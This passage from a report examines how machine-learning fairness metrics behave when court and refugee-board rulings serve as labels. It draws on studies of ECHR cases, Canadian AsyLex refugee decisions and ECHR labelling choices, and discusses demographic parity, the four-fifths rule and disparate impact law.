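Refugee boards and human rights courts record a ruling for nearly every case, and many researchers use that ruling as the label. These bodies have no equivalent of the random tax audits, in which examiners worked out the right answer from scratch.

Much of this work belongs to legal judgment prediction, which trains programs to work out from a text about a case how the court decided it. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forecasting, which uses only information available before the decision, from classifying a case after the court has decided it. Most studies classify, because courts publish their judgments but rarely release claim forms and case files. Researchers have reported high scores on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, China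 and India. But Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, in a position paper on AI and law, list the prediction of court decisions among uses of AI that are inaccurate, hard to evaluate and prone to common machine-learning errors.

### What the metrics measure when the ruling is the label

Suppose a refugee tribunal hears 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 400 people in each group are entitled to protection. In group A, the tribunal grants exactly those 400 claims. In group B, it wrongly disbelieves half of the people entitled to protection and grants only the other 200 claims. A program that copies every ruling has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, measured against those rulings. It therefore satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though it refuses 200 people in group B who are entitled to protection.

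A less accurate copy still carries most of the bias. A program that satisfies equalized odds predicts a grant for a share g × TPR + (1 − g) × FPR of each group, where g is the tribunal's grant rate for that group and the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) are the same for both. Subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

gap in predicted grants = (TPR − FPR) × gap in the tribunal's grants.

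Suppose a tribunal grants 40% of claims from one group and 20% from another. A program that predicts its rulings with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% for both groups will predict grants in 42% and 26% of cases. The program satisfies equalized odds exactly but reproduces 16 points of the tribunal's 20-point gap. If it copied the tribunal more accurately, its gap would be wider.

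Error-rate parity therefore measures how evenly a program reproduces past decisions, whether or not those decisions were fair.

### Fairness tests on human rights cases

*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022), an early and widely used set of fairness tests for legal text, contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and Chinese criminal courts. A program being tested has to identify the topic of the American cases and, for the others, predict something the court decided, such as which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated.

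Chalkidis and colleagues called a program fair if it performed equally well for every group. They measured performance with the F1 score, which for a single outcome is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) and rises with both precision and recall. Macro F1 averages the scores for all possible outcomes, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones. In a footnote, they rejected equalized odds because it often conflicts with the rule of law. But equal F1 scores have the same weakness when the ruling is the label, since a program that reproduces every ruling of a biased court scores 100% for every group.

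On the European cases, macro F1 was 70.2% when the defendant was a central or eastern European state and 48.7% when it was any other state. The number of training cases may explain part of this gap, because 80% of them were against central or eastern European states. It can't explain the Swiss results, where macro F1 was 83.4% for penal law and 56.9% for public law, because public law had more training cases. Chalkidis and colleagues report that the researchers who collected the Swiss data suggest the country's penal case law is more uniform and so easier to predict. If so, the gap reflects how consistently judges decide cases in each field, and could arise without anyone being treated unfairly. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth is true only relative to the judges' interpretation of the law.

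Researchers still apply the standard metrics to these labels. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tried to reduce bias in LegalBERT, a language model trained on legal text, by penalizing representations linked to stereotypes. They tested the method on 1,000 European human rights cases. Averaged over the seven articles with enough cases, the equalized-odds gap fell from 21.6 to 19.3 percentage points for gender and rose from 18.5 to 20.3 for ethnicity. Both changes were within the normal variation between training runs, so they concluded that the method had not reduced disparity.

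Those gaps are hard to interpret because the groups are made up of documents, not people. A case belonged to the protected gender group if its text contained any of 40 gender-related keywords, which put 931 cases in the group and 69 outside it. The ethnicity keywords included "refugee" and "asylum-seeker". A case about a refugee will more often involve inhuman treatment than a case about a property dispute, so equal prediction rates would be a strange goal.

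El Kacemi and colleagues discuss the weakness of the keywords at length, but they treat the outcome labels as ground truth. They describe the labels as alleged violations, although 914 of the 9,000 training cases have none, which would be odd if the labels were allegations. Equalized odds measures how evenly the program identifies applicants' complaints if the labels are allegations, or how evenly it reproduces the court's decisions if they are rulings.

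### Three methods applied to Canadian refugee decisions

Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn’t Statistical*, asked whether methods like these can tell unfair disparities from differences the law allows. They compared three common approaches on AsyLex, a collection of 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022. By their count, 27.1% of the decisions were grants and the rest were refusals.

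The simplest approach compares grant rates across recorded features, such as the year and city of the hearing. Text clustering ignores those features and groups decisions by their wording. A language model from OpenAI converts each full decision into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similarly worded decisions, and an algorithm then divides the decisions into two clusters. To predict outcomes, Barale and colleagues trained a small neural network on the full text and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on the recorded features.

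They also repeated the analysis on 592 decisions by six judges. Three of the judges had refused every claim, and the other three had above-average grant rates.

| | Grant rates by feature | Text clustering | Outcome prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | From 2.5% in 2000 to 40.1% in 2012 | No significant difference | The hearing date is the strongest predictor |
| City | Ottawa 28.4 points below Winnipeg | No significant difference | City matters little |
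| Claimant group | Women 20%, minors 16.4%, LGBTQIA+ claimants 12.2%, against an average of 26.3% | No significant difference for these groups, some by nationality | All demographic features together make up 5.6% of the forest's feature importance |
| Legal ground | Strict and lenient judges cite different grounds | Clusters differ, but not in the same way | Ground matters less than date and other procedural features |
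| Judge | From 0% to 100% | Clusters largely separate the strict judges from the lenient ones | Judge alone predicts poorly |

Barale and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can separate bias from justified discretion, and they count disagreements between the methods as a sign of unreliability. The conclusion is sound, but some of the disagreements are only apparent, because the methods measure different things.

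Claimants win 26.3% of the time on average, and LGBTQIA+ claimants 12.2%, a difference of 14 points. Refusal is still the more likely outcome for both, so a program should predict "refused" in either case. Knowing the claimant's group doesn't change the prediction, so it can't improve accuracy, however much the disparity matters to the people affected. The same reasoning helps explain why a forest given only the judge's identity was right just 73.2% of the time, although judges' grant rates ran from 0% to 100%. The judge's identity changes the best prediction only for judges who grant more than half of their claims.

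Clustering mostly grouped decisions by the language of refusal. Grants made up 7.2% of one cluster, which contained more discussion of credibility, and 40.6% of the other, which contained more references to family ties and vulnerability. Barale and colleagues note that disbelieved claimants receive fairly uniform decisions, while grants rest on more varied reasons. Two decisions can therefore use similar language without raising the same legal issue. If clustering finds no difference by gender, this shows only that gender doesn't much affect the overall wording.

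Barale and colleagues interpret their six-judge comparison with too little caution. They report a chi-square test with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁷ for the difference in grant rates between the strict and lenient judges, but they had picked the strict judges for refusing everyone, so a difference was certain. For the same reason, minors and LGBTQIA+ claimants were certain to do no worse before the lenient judges.

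The comparison of legal grounds has the same flaw. The strict judges granted 0% of claims on grounds of nationality, and the lenient judges granted 60% on grounds of political opinion. This doesn't show that the ground affects the result, because the strict judges granted 0% on every ground. However, the three disadvantaged groups in the subset went to the strict judges disproportionately often, which suggests that the board did not assign cases at random.

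### The highest recall for the group with the lowest grant rate

Barale and colleagues tested group fairness using equal opportunity, which requires equal recall across groups. Recall is the share of granted claims that the program predicts as grants. The last column of this table, calculated from the grant rates, shows how often a program would be right if it always predicted refusal.

| | Grant rate | Forest's recall | Forest's accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting refusal |
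|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20.0% | 80.8% | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| Men | – | 86.1% | 80.6% | – |
| Claims with minors | 16.4% | 88.7% | 84.9% | 83.6% |
| LGBTQIA+ claimants | 12.2% | 93.9% | 88.6% | 87.8% |

LGBTQIA+ claimants have the lowest grant rate and the highest recall. An auditor who looked only at equal opportunity would conclude that this group gets the best treatment and women the worst.

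The reason is that recall's denominator includes only the claims the board granted. Out of 1,000 LGBTQIA+ claims, the board granted 122, and the forest identified about 115 of them. The other 878 claims don't affect recall. Suppose the board should have granted 150 of those 878, and the forest predicted refusal for all 150. Recall measured against the rulings would still be 93.9%, but measured against the correct outcomes it would be 115 out of 272, or 42%. The reported figure would also be 93.9% if the board had decided every claim correctly, so an auditor can't use it to tell a fair board from an unfair one.

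High recall may even be a sign that a group's chances depended too heavily on which judge heard the case. If a few lenient judges issued most of the grants to LGBTQIA+ claimants, a forest with the judge's identity as an input could identify those grants easily, which would raise the group's recall. The study doesn't test this explanation, but the large differences between strict and lenient judges make it plausible.

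Barale and colleagues write that such measures are hard to interpret without ground truth, and they don't claim that the recall figures prove fair or unfair treatment. The figures are still a useful warning, because many audits report a recall gap without giving the grant rates alongside it. Barale and colleagues also give no group sizes or margins of error. With so few grants to LGBTQIA+ claimants, a handful of cases in the test data could move that group's recall by several points.

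### How well the programs predicted

We can learn little about rulings from a program that can't predict them, so the accuracy of these models matters too. On the full dataset, always predicting refusal would be right in 72.9% of cases. A forest given one set of features at a time was right in 73.0% to 74.1%, depending on the set. A forest given all the features was right in 79.1%, a modest improvement, but for women it was less accurate than always predicting refusal.

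Features knowable before the hearing, such as the claimant's origin and documents, gave 73.9%. The best single set, at 74.1%, was the judge's written justification for the decision, including findings on credibility. Someone forecasting the decision wouldn't have that justification.

The study's text says that accuracy reached 93.8%, but its results table lists 93.8% as the F1 score of the full forest on the six-judge subset and gives that forest's accuracy as 77.0%. Always predicting refusal would be right for 427 of the subset's 592 cases, or 72.1%.

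The two scores can't both describe the same predictions, because macro F1 for a yes-or-no outcome can never be higher than accuracy. Let a be the share of all cases that a program correctly predicts as grants, b the share it correctly predicts as refusals, and e the share it gets wrong. The F1 scores for the two outcomes are 2a/(2a + e) and 2b/(2b + e). For a given e, their average, the macro F1, is highest when a and b are equal, and it then equals the accuracy, 1 − e. The scores for the full dataset are also inconsistent, since the forest's accuracy of 79.1% and recall of 82.7% imply a macro F1 of about 76%, but the table gives 89.8%.

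One possible cause is oversampling, in which researchers repeat cases with the rarer outcome so that a program has more of them to learn from. If Barale and colleagues repeated cases before splitting the data for cross-validation, copies of the same decision could have ended up in both the training and validation data, which would inflate the F1 scores. The study doesn't describe the procedure in enough detail to confirm this, and it identifies refusals as the rarer outcome even though they make up nearly three-quarters of the data. The test-set accuracies are therefore safer to rely on than the F1 scores.

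### Whether the text contained the answer

The neural network did far better than the forests, with an accuracy of 94.9% and a recall between 97.8% and 99.8% for every group. Its input was the full text of each decision, which normally includes the result. The *Dataset Card for AsyLex* says the raw files contain the text of all the documents, and lists a separate file of "determination" sentences that should directly state the outcome. Barale and colleagues do not mention removing such sentences before training.

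The labels introduce a further circularity. *AsyLex* (Barale, Klaisoongnoen and colleagues, 2023), the dataset's original paper, reports that the researchers checked 1,682 outcomes by hand. For the rest, one program found the determination sentences and another classified them as grants or refusals. The neural network in the later study may therefore have learned mainly to find the sentences that had produced its labels.

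In the 2023 paper, programs that received only determination sentences classified them with up to 99.3% accuracy. Programs that received details from the first page of the decision, such as dates and places, reached at most 74.8%, compared with 72.4% for always predicting refusal. The neural network's 94.9% is much closer to the accuracy of programs that could read the result than to that of programs that had to predict it. This doesn't prove that the network relied on the result, but it is enough reason to disregard its near-perfect recall as evidence of fairness.

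Removing the final sentence may not be enough to hide the outcome. Watson and colleagues studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, using case summaries written by a language model that was told to leave out the outcome. Legal experts still found hints of the result in 289 of the 1,128 test claims. A summary might say that the employer "failed to" do something, which is the tribunal's finding rather than a neutral fact. The researchers identified 200 three-word phrases that might reveal the result, 4% of the phrases their model used. A model trained on those 200 phrases alone predicted outcomes better than doctoral students in employment law who had the same summaries.

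Watson and colleagues then removed the phrases and trained a new model, which performed almost as well. They take this as evidence that judgments still contain useful information after cleaning. They may be right, but the cleaning was rough. A language model had sorted all 5,000 phrases into suspicious and harmless ones, and a law professor who independently classified a sample of 30 from both groups agreed with it on only 53%. Some hints probably survived, so the small drop in performance doesn't show that the new model was forecasting.

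Language models can be very poor at predicting a ruling that has been removed from the text. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models only the facts section of French decisions, nearly all from the country's highest court for civil and criminal cases. Seven of the models chose the right outcome from seven options 30% to 41% of the time, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common one. The test was hard because the models had no special training for it. On an easier task, identifying the type of a Dutch document, a keyword search with no AI model was right 96% of the time because the type was printed in the text.

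### Which refugee decisions have labels

Only 26,655 of the 59,112 AsyLex decisions (45%) have a usable outcome, so the larger figure also overstates the evidence on outcomes. The researchers had 1,682 outcomes checked by hand and 30,944 labelled automatically, but 5,971 of the automatic labels are "uncertain". The grant rate among the usable outcomes is 26.3%, the same as the average that Barale and colleagues use when they compare claimant groups, so those comparisons probably rest on this smaller set.

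Some of the contrasts come from very few cases. The collection contains 183 documents from 2000, the year with the 2.5% grant rate. Winnipeg accounts for about 135 (0.48%) of the 28,127 documents with a known hearing location, and not all of the Winnipeg documents have a usable outcome. The 28-point gap between Ottawa and Winnipeg is therefore weaker evidence than the size of the dataset suggests.

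The documents also include different types of decisions. The researchers could identify the tribunal in 23,022 documents, and 92% of these were appeals. A successful appeal may lead to a new hearing instead of refugee status, so a "granted" label may not always mean the claimant received protection.

More seriously, AsyLex contains only decisions that the authorities published. Barale and colleagues say that others stay unpublished for privacy reasons, and that their figures describe this sample, not Canadian refugee decisions in general. Selective publication can create a disparity by itself. Suppose the board hears 1,000 claims from each of two groups and grants half of them in both. It publishes 20% of refusals in both groups, but it publishes 10% of grants in the first group and 3% in the second, because claimants in the second group have more to fear from exposure. Researchers would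 then see 50 grants and 100 refusals in the first group, a grant rate of 33%, and 15 grants and 100 refusals in the second, a grant rate of 13%.

Nobody has shown that this happened to LGBTQIA+ claimants in AsyLex. But because it is possible, their 12.2% grant rate can't be used as an estimate of how the board treated them. Barale and colleagues answer that the sampling problem doesn't affect their main argument, because they compare methods with one another, not with the truth. This defence works for their claim that the methods give different signals, but not for the disparities themselves.

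### Nine ways to label the same judgment

Even with a complete set of published rulings, researchers may have to choose which ruling to use as the label. The European Court of Human Rights usually decides cases in a Chamber of seven judges. A few cases then go to the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 whose decisions are final. Steging and Zbiegień treated the Grand Chamber's rulings as ground truth. Under that choice, a Chamber judgment that never reached the Grand Chamber has an indeterminate label, because nobody knows how the larger panel would have ruled.

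One study used 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases about the right to a fair trial to compare nine ways of handling the Chamber labels. The methods can give very different answers when, for example, a Chamber finds a violation by four votes to three.

| Method | Label for the 4–3 judgment |
|---|---|
| Trust the Chamber | Violation |
| Grand Chamber cases only | None; the case drops out |
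| Grand Chamber cases only, weighted | None; Grand Chamber cases that resemble Chamber cases count for more |
| Nearest neighbour | The ruling in the Grand Chamber case with the most similar text |
| All judges | Seven copies of the case, four labelled "violation" and three "no violation", each with one-seventh of the weight |
| Average judge | 0.57, the share of judges who found a violation |
| Any vote for a violation | Violation |
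| Any vote against a violation | No violation |
| Unanimous cases only | None; the case drops out |

Each method relies on an assumption that nobody can check. Trusting the Chamber, the usual practice in the field, assumes the Grand Chamber would have agreed. Using only Grand Chamber cases assumes they are a random sample, although parties tend to seek referral when they dislike the result. The "any vote" methods assume a lone dissenter is right, whichever way that judge voted.

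Steging and Zbiegień trained the same kind of language model with each method, using cases from before 2015, and averaged the results over seven training sets. For one later case, the average predicted chance of a violation ranged from 0.02, when the models were trained only on unanimous cases, to 0.93, when any vote for a violation was enough to label a training case as a violation. The range was equally wide for a second case. Both were ordinary Chamber cases, and the researchers found no clear reason why the predictions differed so much.

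The models were weak, however. Steging and Zbiegień scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 100 is perfect and zero is no better than chance. Average scores on the Grand Chamber test cases ranged from −5.9 to 23.1. With only 34 such cases, a single model guessing at random would typically score about 17 points above or below zero, so the best score is not clearly better than guessing. Scores on 871 later Chamber cases ranged from 0.1 to 16.2, but that test uses the disputed labels.

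A weak model's prediction for a case can change for reasons unrelated to that case. Steging and Zbiegień balanced their training sets so that half of the original labels were violations. Counting every case with at least one vote for a violation as a violation raises that share, and a model trained on the new labels will predict more violations overall. The experiment is good evidence that labelling choices can affect predictions, but the range from 0.02 to 0.93 comes from two cases they chose to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how much predictions typically change.

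A labelling rule can distort a fairness audit if it affects groups differently. Suppose judges were unanimous in every violation they found in group A, but at least one judge dissented in a third of those they found in group B. If a single vote against a violation is enough to label the case a non-violation, group A's labels stay the same, but a third of group B's violations become non-violations. Each group's error rates would then depend partly on how often judges had dissented in its cases.

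Treating Chamber rulings as uncertain is open to dispute. A Chamber judgment binds the parties unless the Grand Chamber changes it. If a correct ruling is whatever the court finally endorses, most of the 5,902 Chamber labels are correct. Steging and Zbiegień choose the Grand Chamber because it is the court's highest authority, but they acknowledge that the legal position is more nuanced.

### When copying the rulings is the right aim

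Some uses of legal judgment prediction don't depend on whether the court was right, because the ruling itself is the outcome of interest, not a proxy for the correct decision. For example, a lawyer advising a client on whether to appeal wants to know what the judges will do, and even a biased ruling decides the case.

Error rates then have a clear meaning, and unequal error rates can do harm. Suppose a legal aid office accepted only claims that the random forest in the AsyLex study marked as likely grants. If the reported recall figures held, the office would turn away 19% of the women whose claims would have succeeded, but only 6% of the LGBTQIA+ claimants whose claims would have succeeded. The women would have good reason to complain about the tool. However, the figures would not show whether the board had treated either group fairly, and the office would accept few LGBTQIA+ claimants in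 total because the board had granted few of their claims.

A forecasting tool also has to work with what people know before the ruling. Watson and colleagues cite an experiment by Medvedeva and colleagues on the European Court of Human Rights, in which performance dropped when the programs used documents from before the judgment. The drop may have come partly from losing hints about the result and partly from losing facts that the court learned later. A lawyer forecasting a ruling has neither kind of information, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

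The other good reason to predict rulings is to study courts. The Refugee Law Lab collected the online dockets of all immigration cases filed in Canada's Federal Court between 1997 and 2022, partly so that researchers could look for patterns in the court's decisions. A full docket avoids the selection problem of published judgments. If a program can predict a ruling from the judge's name, outcomes vary with the judge or with something related to the judge, such as the kinds of cases each one hears. Barale and colleagues rightly add that this alone doesn't make the outcomes unfair.

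A perfect copy of the Canadian board, though, would make no errors for any group, and it would still grant only 12.2% of the LGBTQIA+ claims in AsyLex. This kind of research therefore needs to explain that grant rate rather than compare the program's errors. Researchers can calculate the rate without training a program.

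## Comparing group rates without an answer key

An auditor can calculate a group's grant rate from the number of people who applied and the number who succeeded. If nobody can establish which refusals were wrong, the auditor may have little else to work with, so demographic parity, which compares these rates across groups, becomes the default test. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes this happening in the Netherlands. Dutch researchers have compared group rates to study how minorities fare in the criminal justice system and how officials checked students' eligibility for grants. In its 2025 standards on risk profiling, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends the comparison when an agency uses a profile to choose whom to investigate.

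The Dutch version requires each group's share of the people selected to equal its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to demographic parity. If a group makes up 30% of the population and 30% of the people selected, its selection rate equals the overall rate. If this holds for every group, all groups have the same selection rate.

### What equal rates assume

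Unequal rates are a sign of unfairness if the groups have the same base rate, because an accurate office would then decide in favour of each group equally often. Equal rates can also be a reasonable aim when base rates differ, if the difference is itself an injustice that the office shouldn't pass on, or if nobody has a stronger right to the benefit than anyone else.

Free rides to court are an example of such a benefit. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, simulated a city with a $10,000 budget for rides and 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents who had court dates. The Black residents lived farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. The plan that got the most people to court produced 730 extra appearances and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides produced 710 extra appearances. A city could reasonably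 accept 20 fewer appearances for an even split, since no resident has a legal right to a ride.

Parity is harder to defend when the right decision depends on facts about each person. In another example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, patients benefit from diabetes screening if their risk is above 1.5%, and a larger share of Asian patients than white patients is above that threshold. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to skip Asian patients with a risk of 2% and screen white patients with a risk of 1.2%, which is the wrong decision for both groups of patients.

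Equal selection rates can also hide unequal error rates. Bargh and colleagues imagine a bank that preselects 30% of mortgage applicants from each of two age groups. A third of the older applicants would repay on time, but only a tenth of the younger ones would. The bank preselects 70% of the good payers in both groups. To reach 30% in each group, it also preselects 10% of the bad payers in the older group and 26% in the younger group.

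Bargh and colleagues therefore advise auditors to check whether base rates differ between groups before relying on parity. The advice is sound but often hard to follow, because auditors tend to use parity when they don't have the data to calculate base rates. For bail, Arnold and colleagues were able to estimate each group's average risk without knowing every outcome, but no comparable method exists for asylum.

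### The formulas

Let g₍A₎ and g₍B₎ be two groups' rates of favourable decisions, with g₍B₎ the higher. A procedure fails the four-fifths rule if

g₍A₎/g₍B₎ < 0.8.

Four US agencies adopted the rule in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out when employers had to justify a hiring test.

The ratio doesn't account for chance. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* compares two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the four-fifths rule for disadvantaging men instead.

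A significance test asks how easily chance could produce the gap. A common one calculates

z = (g₍B₎ − g₍A₎)/√[g(1 − g)(1/n₍A₎ + 1/n₍B₎)],

where g is the rate for both groups combined and n₍A₎ and n₍B₎ are their sizes. If the groups really had equal chances, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. It is 0.5 for the smaller firm and 1.6 for the larger one, so neither gap is significant at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, z would be 5.2.

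In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 people in each group, rates of 50% and 49% give a z-score of 4.5, although few people would call that gap serious. American courts therefore tend to consider both the size of a gap and its statistical significance.

Conditional parity compares only people who are alike in some respect that the law allows the office to consider:

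P(D = 1 | A, L = l) = P(D = 1 | B, L = l) for every value l.

Here D = 1 is a favourable decision and L is the permitted factor, such as country of origin. Rehaag applied the same idea to decision-makers by calculating the grant rate to expect from each Canadian board member, given the countries in that member's caseload.

### An example in which women are both ahead and behind

Suppose an asylum office decides claims from 1,000 women and 1,000 men, who come from two countries.

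| | Women granted asylum | Men granted asylum | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 160 of 800 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 1.33 |
| Country Y | 120 of 200 (60%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | 1.09 |
| Total | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 0.60 |

Overall, the women's grant rate is 19 points lower than the men's. The ratio of 0.60 fails the four-fifths rule, and with a z of 8.8, chance is not a plausible explanation. But within each country, the women's rate is 5 points higher. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens here because 80% of the women come from X, where most claims fail, and 80% of the men come from Y. If half of each sex had come from each country, and the grant rates for women and men within each country had stayed the same, the office would have granted 40% of the women's claims and 35% of the men's.

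The four-fifths rule gives a third answer. Men's grant rate is five percentage points below women's in both countries. In country X, men's rate is 0.75 of women's, so the office fails the rule for disadvantaging men. In country Y, the ratio is 0.92, which passes. Neither gap is statistically significant alone, but a standard test that combines the two countries gives a z of about 2.0, right at the cut-off for significance.

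Whether to hold country constant is a legal question. Suppose country X is a stable democracy where few people face persecution. Its low grant rate is then correct, and an auditor should compare women from X with men from X.

Now suppose that most of the women from X fled forced marriages, and the office wrongly believes that a forced marriage can never amount to persecution. If it applied the law correctly, half of the women from X would win asylum, and women's overall rate would rise from 28% to 52%. The rate for men from X, who mostly have weak claims of other kinds, would stay at 15%. The office's mistake falls almost entirely on women, but a comparison within each country shows women winning asylum more often than men. This is the included-variable bias that also affects bail studies.

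The table is identical in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to read the decisions about X and know what the law says about forced marriage.

Holding more factors constant also leaves fewer people to compare. Twenty countries, five legal grounds and two procedures make 200 combinations. An office with 2,000 claims would average ten claims per combination, too few to reveal anything but extreme differences.

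### Why asylum rates should differ by nationality

In employment law, a decision-maker should normally ignore religion and national origin, but an asylum officer has to consider them because nationality, religion and political opinion are among the legal grounds for protection. The officer has to ask who the applicant is and what happens to such people in their home country. Governments and armed groups choose their victims by these traits, so the share of applicants with a valid claim will differ between groups. An office that decides every claim correctly will therefore have unequal grant rates.

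Suppose a country persecutes a religious minority, and 600 of 1,000 asylum applicants from the minority are entitled to asylum, compared with 50 of 1,000 from the majority. Correct decisions would give grant rates of 60% and 5%, a ratio of 0.08. To equalize the rates without changing the total number of grants, the asylum office would have to refuse 275 people who are entitled to protection and accept 275 who aren't.

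This is a decisive argument against requiring parity by nationality, religion or political opinion, but it doesn't show that any particular gap is justified. If the office wrongly refused 200 of the 600 entitled people from the minority, their grant rate would be 40%, still eight times the majority's. An auditor looking for groups with low grant rates would not notice those wrongful refusals.

Differences in asylum approval rates between nationalities can also be evidence of unlawful treatment. In the 1980s, the United States refused nearly all asylum claims from Salvadorans and Guatemalans, whose governments it supported. Churches and refugee organisations sued. In the 1991 settlement of *American Baptist Churches v. Thornburgh*, the government agreed to decide many of the claims again and accepted that foreign policy was irrelevant to whether someone had a well-founded fear of persecution.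 The low approval rates were useful evidence because critics could compare them with conditions in the two countries and with the treatment of people fleeing governments that the United States opposed.

Parity is more informative for traits that have no bearing on the claim, and for stages of the procedure before officials judge the risk of persecution.

| Comparison | What a gap suggests |
|---|---|
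| Grant rates by nationality, religion or political opinion | Little by itself, since the share of valid claims should differ |
| Grant rates by sexual orientation | Little by itself if orientation is often the reason for the claim, as it may be for the LGBTQIA+ claimants in AsyLex |
| Grant rates by sex, for the same country and kind of claim | Possible unequal treatment, or a difference in risk that the office should be able to describe |
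| Grant rates by hearing office, for similar applicants | Inconsistent standards, if applicants don't choose the office |
| Missing interpreters or lost files, by nationality | Unequal service, since every applicant needs a fair hearing |
| Use of a fast procedure, by nationality | A deliberate policy, which the office should be able to justify |

Credibility findings are harder to classify. An applicant's religion may affect how dangerous it would be to return home, but it is no reason to disbelieve the applicant. But groups could differ in the share of applicants who tell the truth or have documents, so a gap in credibility findings justifies reading the case files but doesn't prove prejudice.

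### What a disparity does in court

American disparate impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither was closely related to doing the work, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The Supreme Court held that the employer could be liable without intending to discriminate. Congress later amended the employment statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, to set out how such a claim works:

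1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less impact.

Group rates matter mainly at the first step of a disparate impact case. In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), Nachbar calls "disparate impact" a misleading name because the impact only triggers an inquiry into the employer's reasons. Nachbar also argues that discrimination law is a side constraint, which limits how people may pursue their aims but doesn't give them a quantity to maximize. A developer who trains a program to equalize selection rates is therefore optimizing a measure whose only legal role is to trigger that inquiry.

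Title VII covers employment, so it doesn't apply to most of the decisions in this report. The Constitution binds courts and agencies, but since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) a constitutional claim of racial discrimination has required proof of a discriminatory purpose. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers state and local bodies that receive federal money, such as police forces and welfare offices. Several agencies wrote disparate impact rules under Title VI, but the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that individuals can't sue to enforce them. Title VI doesn't cover the federal government's own programmes, such as the immigration courts and the IRS. In an American immigration court, the ratio of 0.60 could therefore support a claim of intentional discrimination, but it wouldn't by itself oblige the government to justify the disparity.

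European Union law has a similar doctrine, indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule or practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Suppose a welfare office investigates every claimant who sends money abroad, and most of these claimants come from immigrant families. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim. The rule is appropriate only if knowing who sends money abroad helps the office identify fraud, and necessary only if no other method would work as well while burdening claimants less.

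The directive sets no numerical threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a British requirement of two years' employment for protection against unfair dismissal. The EU's Court of Justice said this gap did not appear large enough to suggest sex discrimination, but that a smaller gap could if it persisted for years.

The directive covers social protection, including welfare benefits, but it excludes differences of treatment based on nationality and does not affect the rules on the entry and residence of foreigners. Like American law, it is therefore more useful for auditing a welfare office than an asylum authority.

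A claimant can use parity to start a case without knowing who committed fraud, but the missing labels become a problem again at the justification stage. The office can't show that sending money abroad predicts fraud unless it knows who committed fraud. If the office bears the burden of justification, it may lose because nobody collected that evidence.

### The case against the four-fifths rule

Raghavan and Kim show that the four-fifths rule was never the legal definition of discrimination, though software developers often treat it that way. The 1978 guidelines called it a rule of thumb for choosing which employers to scrutinize, and allowed exceptions in both directions. The Supreme Court described it similarly in 1988, and appeals courts have declined to treat it as binding. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove disparate impact.

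The four-fifths rule is also a poor measure of how much a practice matters, because the ratio of selection rates depends heavily on how selective the practice is. If an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails. If it hires 90% and 73%, the ratio is 0.81 and it passes, although the second gap affects 34 times as many people per thousand Black applicants.

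Raghavan and Kim worry most about developers building programs to pass a test of group rates. Many developers test a hiring model, remove the data that cause a gap between groups' selection rates, and repeat until the gap is small enough. A firm can also add well-qualified women to its test data, so that the model selects more women in the test but no more in practice. Or it can use a smaller test population, which makes a gap less likely to be statistically significant. A public agency could similarly leave out withdrawn claims or count only decisions made after a hearing.

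Significance tests share many of these weaknesses. A model that chooses people at random would usually pass any parity test but be useless. Raghavan and Kim therefore want audits before deployment to also report overall accuracy, accuracy for each group, and calibration. These measures are useful to a firm that predicts how long employees will stay, because it has records of past employees. But all three need labels, so they would add little to an audit of asylum decisions.

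### The American retreat since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejects disparate impact liability. According to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's annual review, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the order directs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to remove disparate impact claims from its enforcement work.

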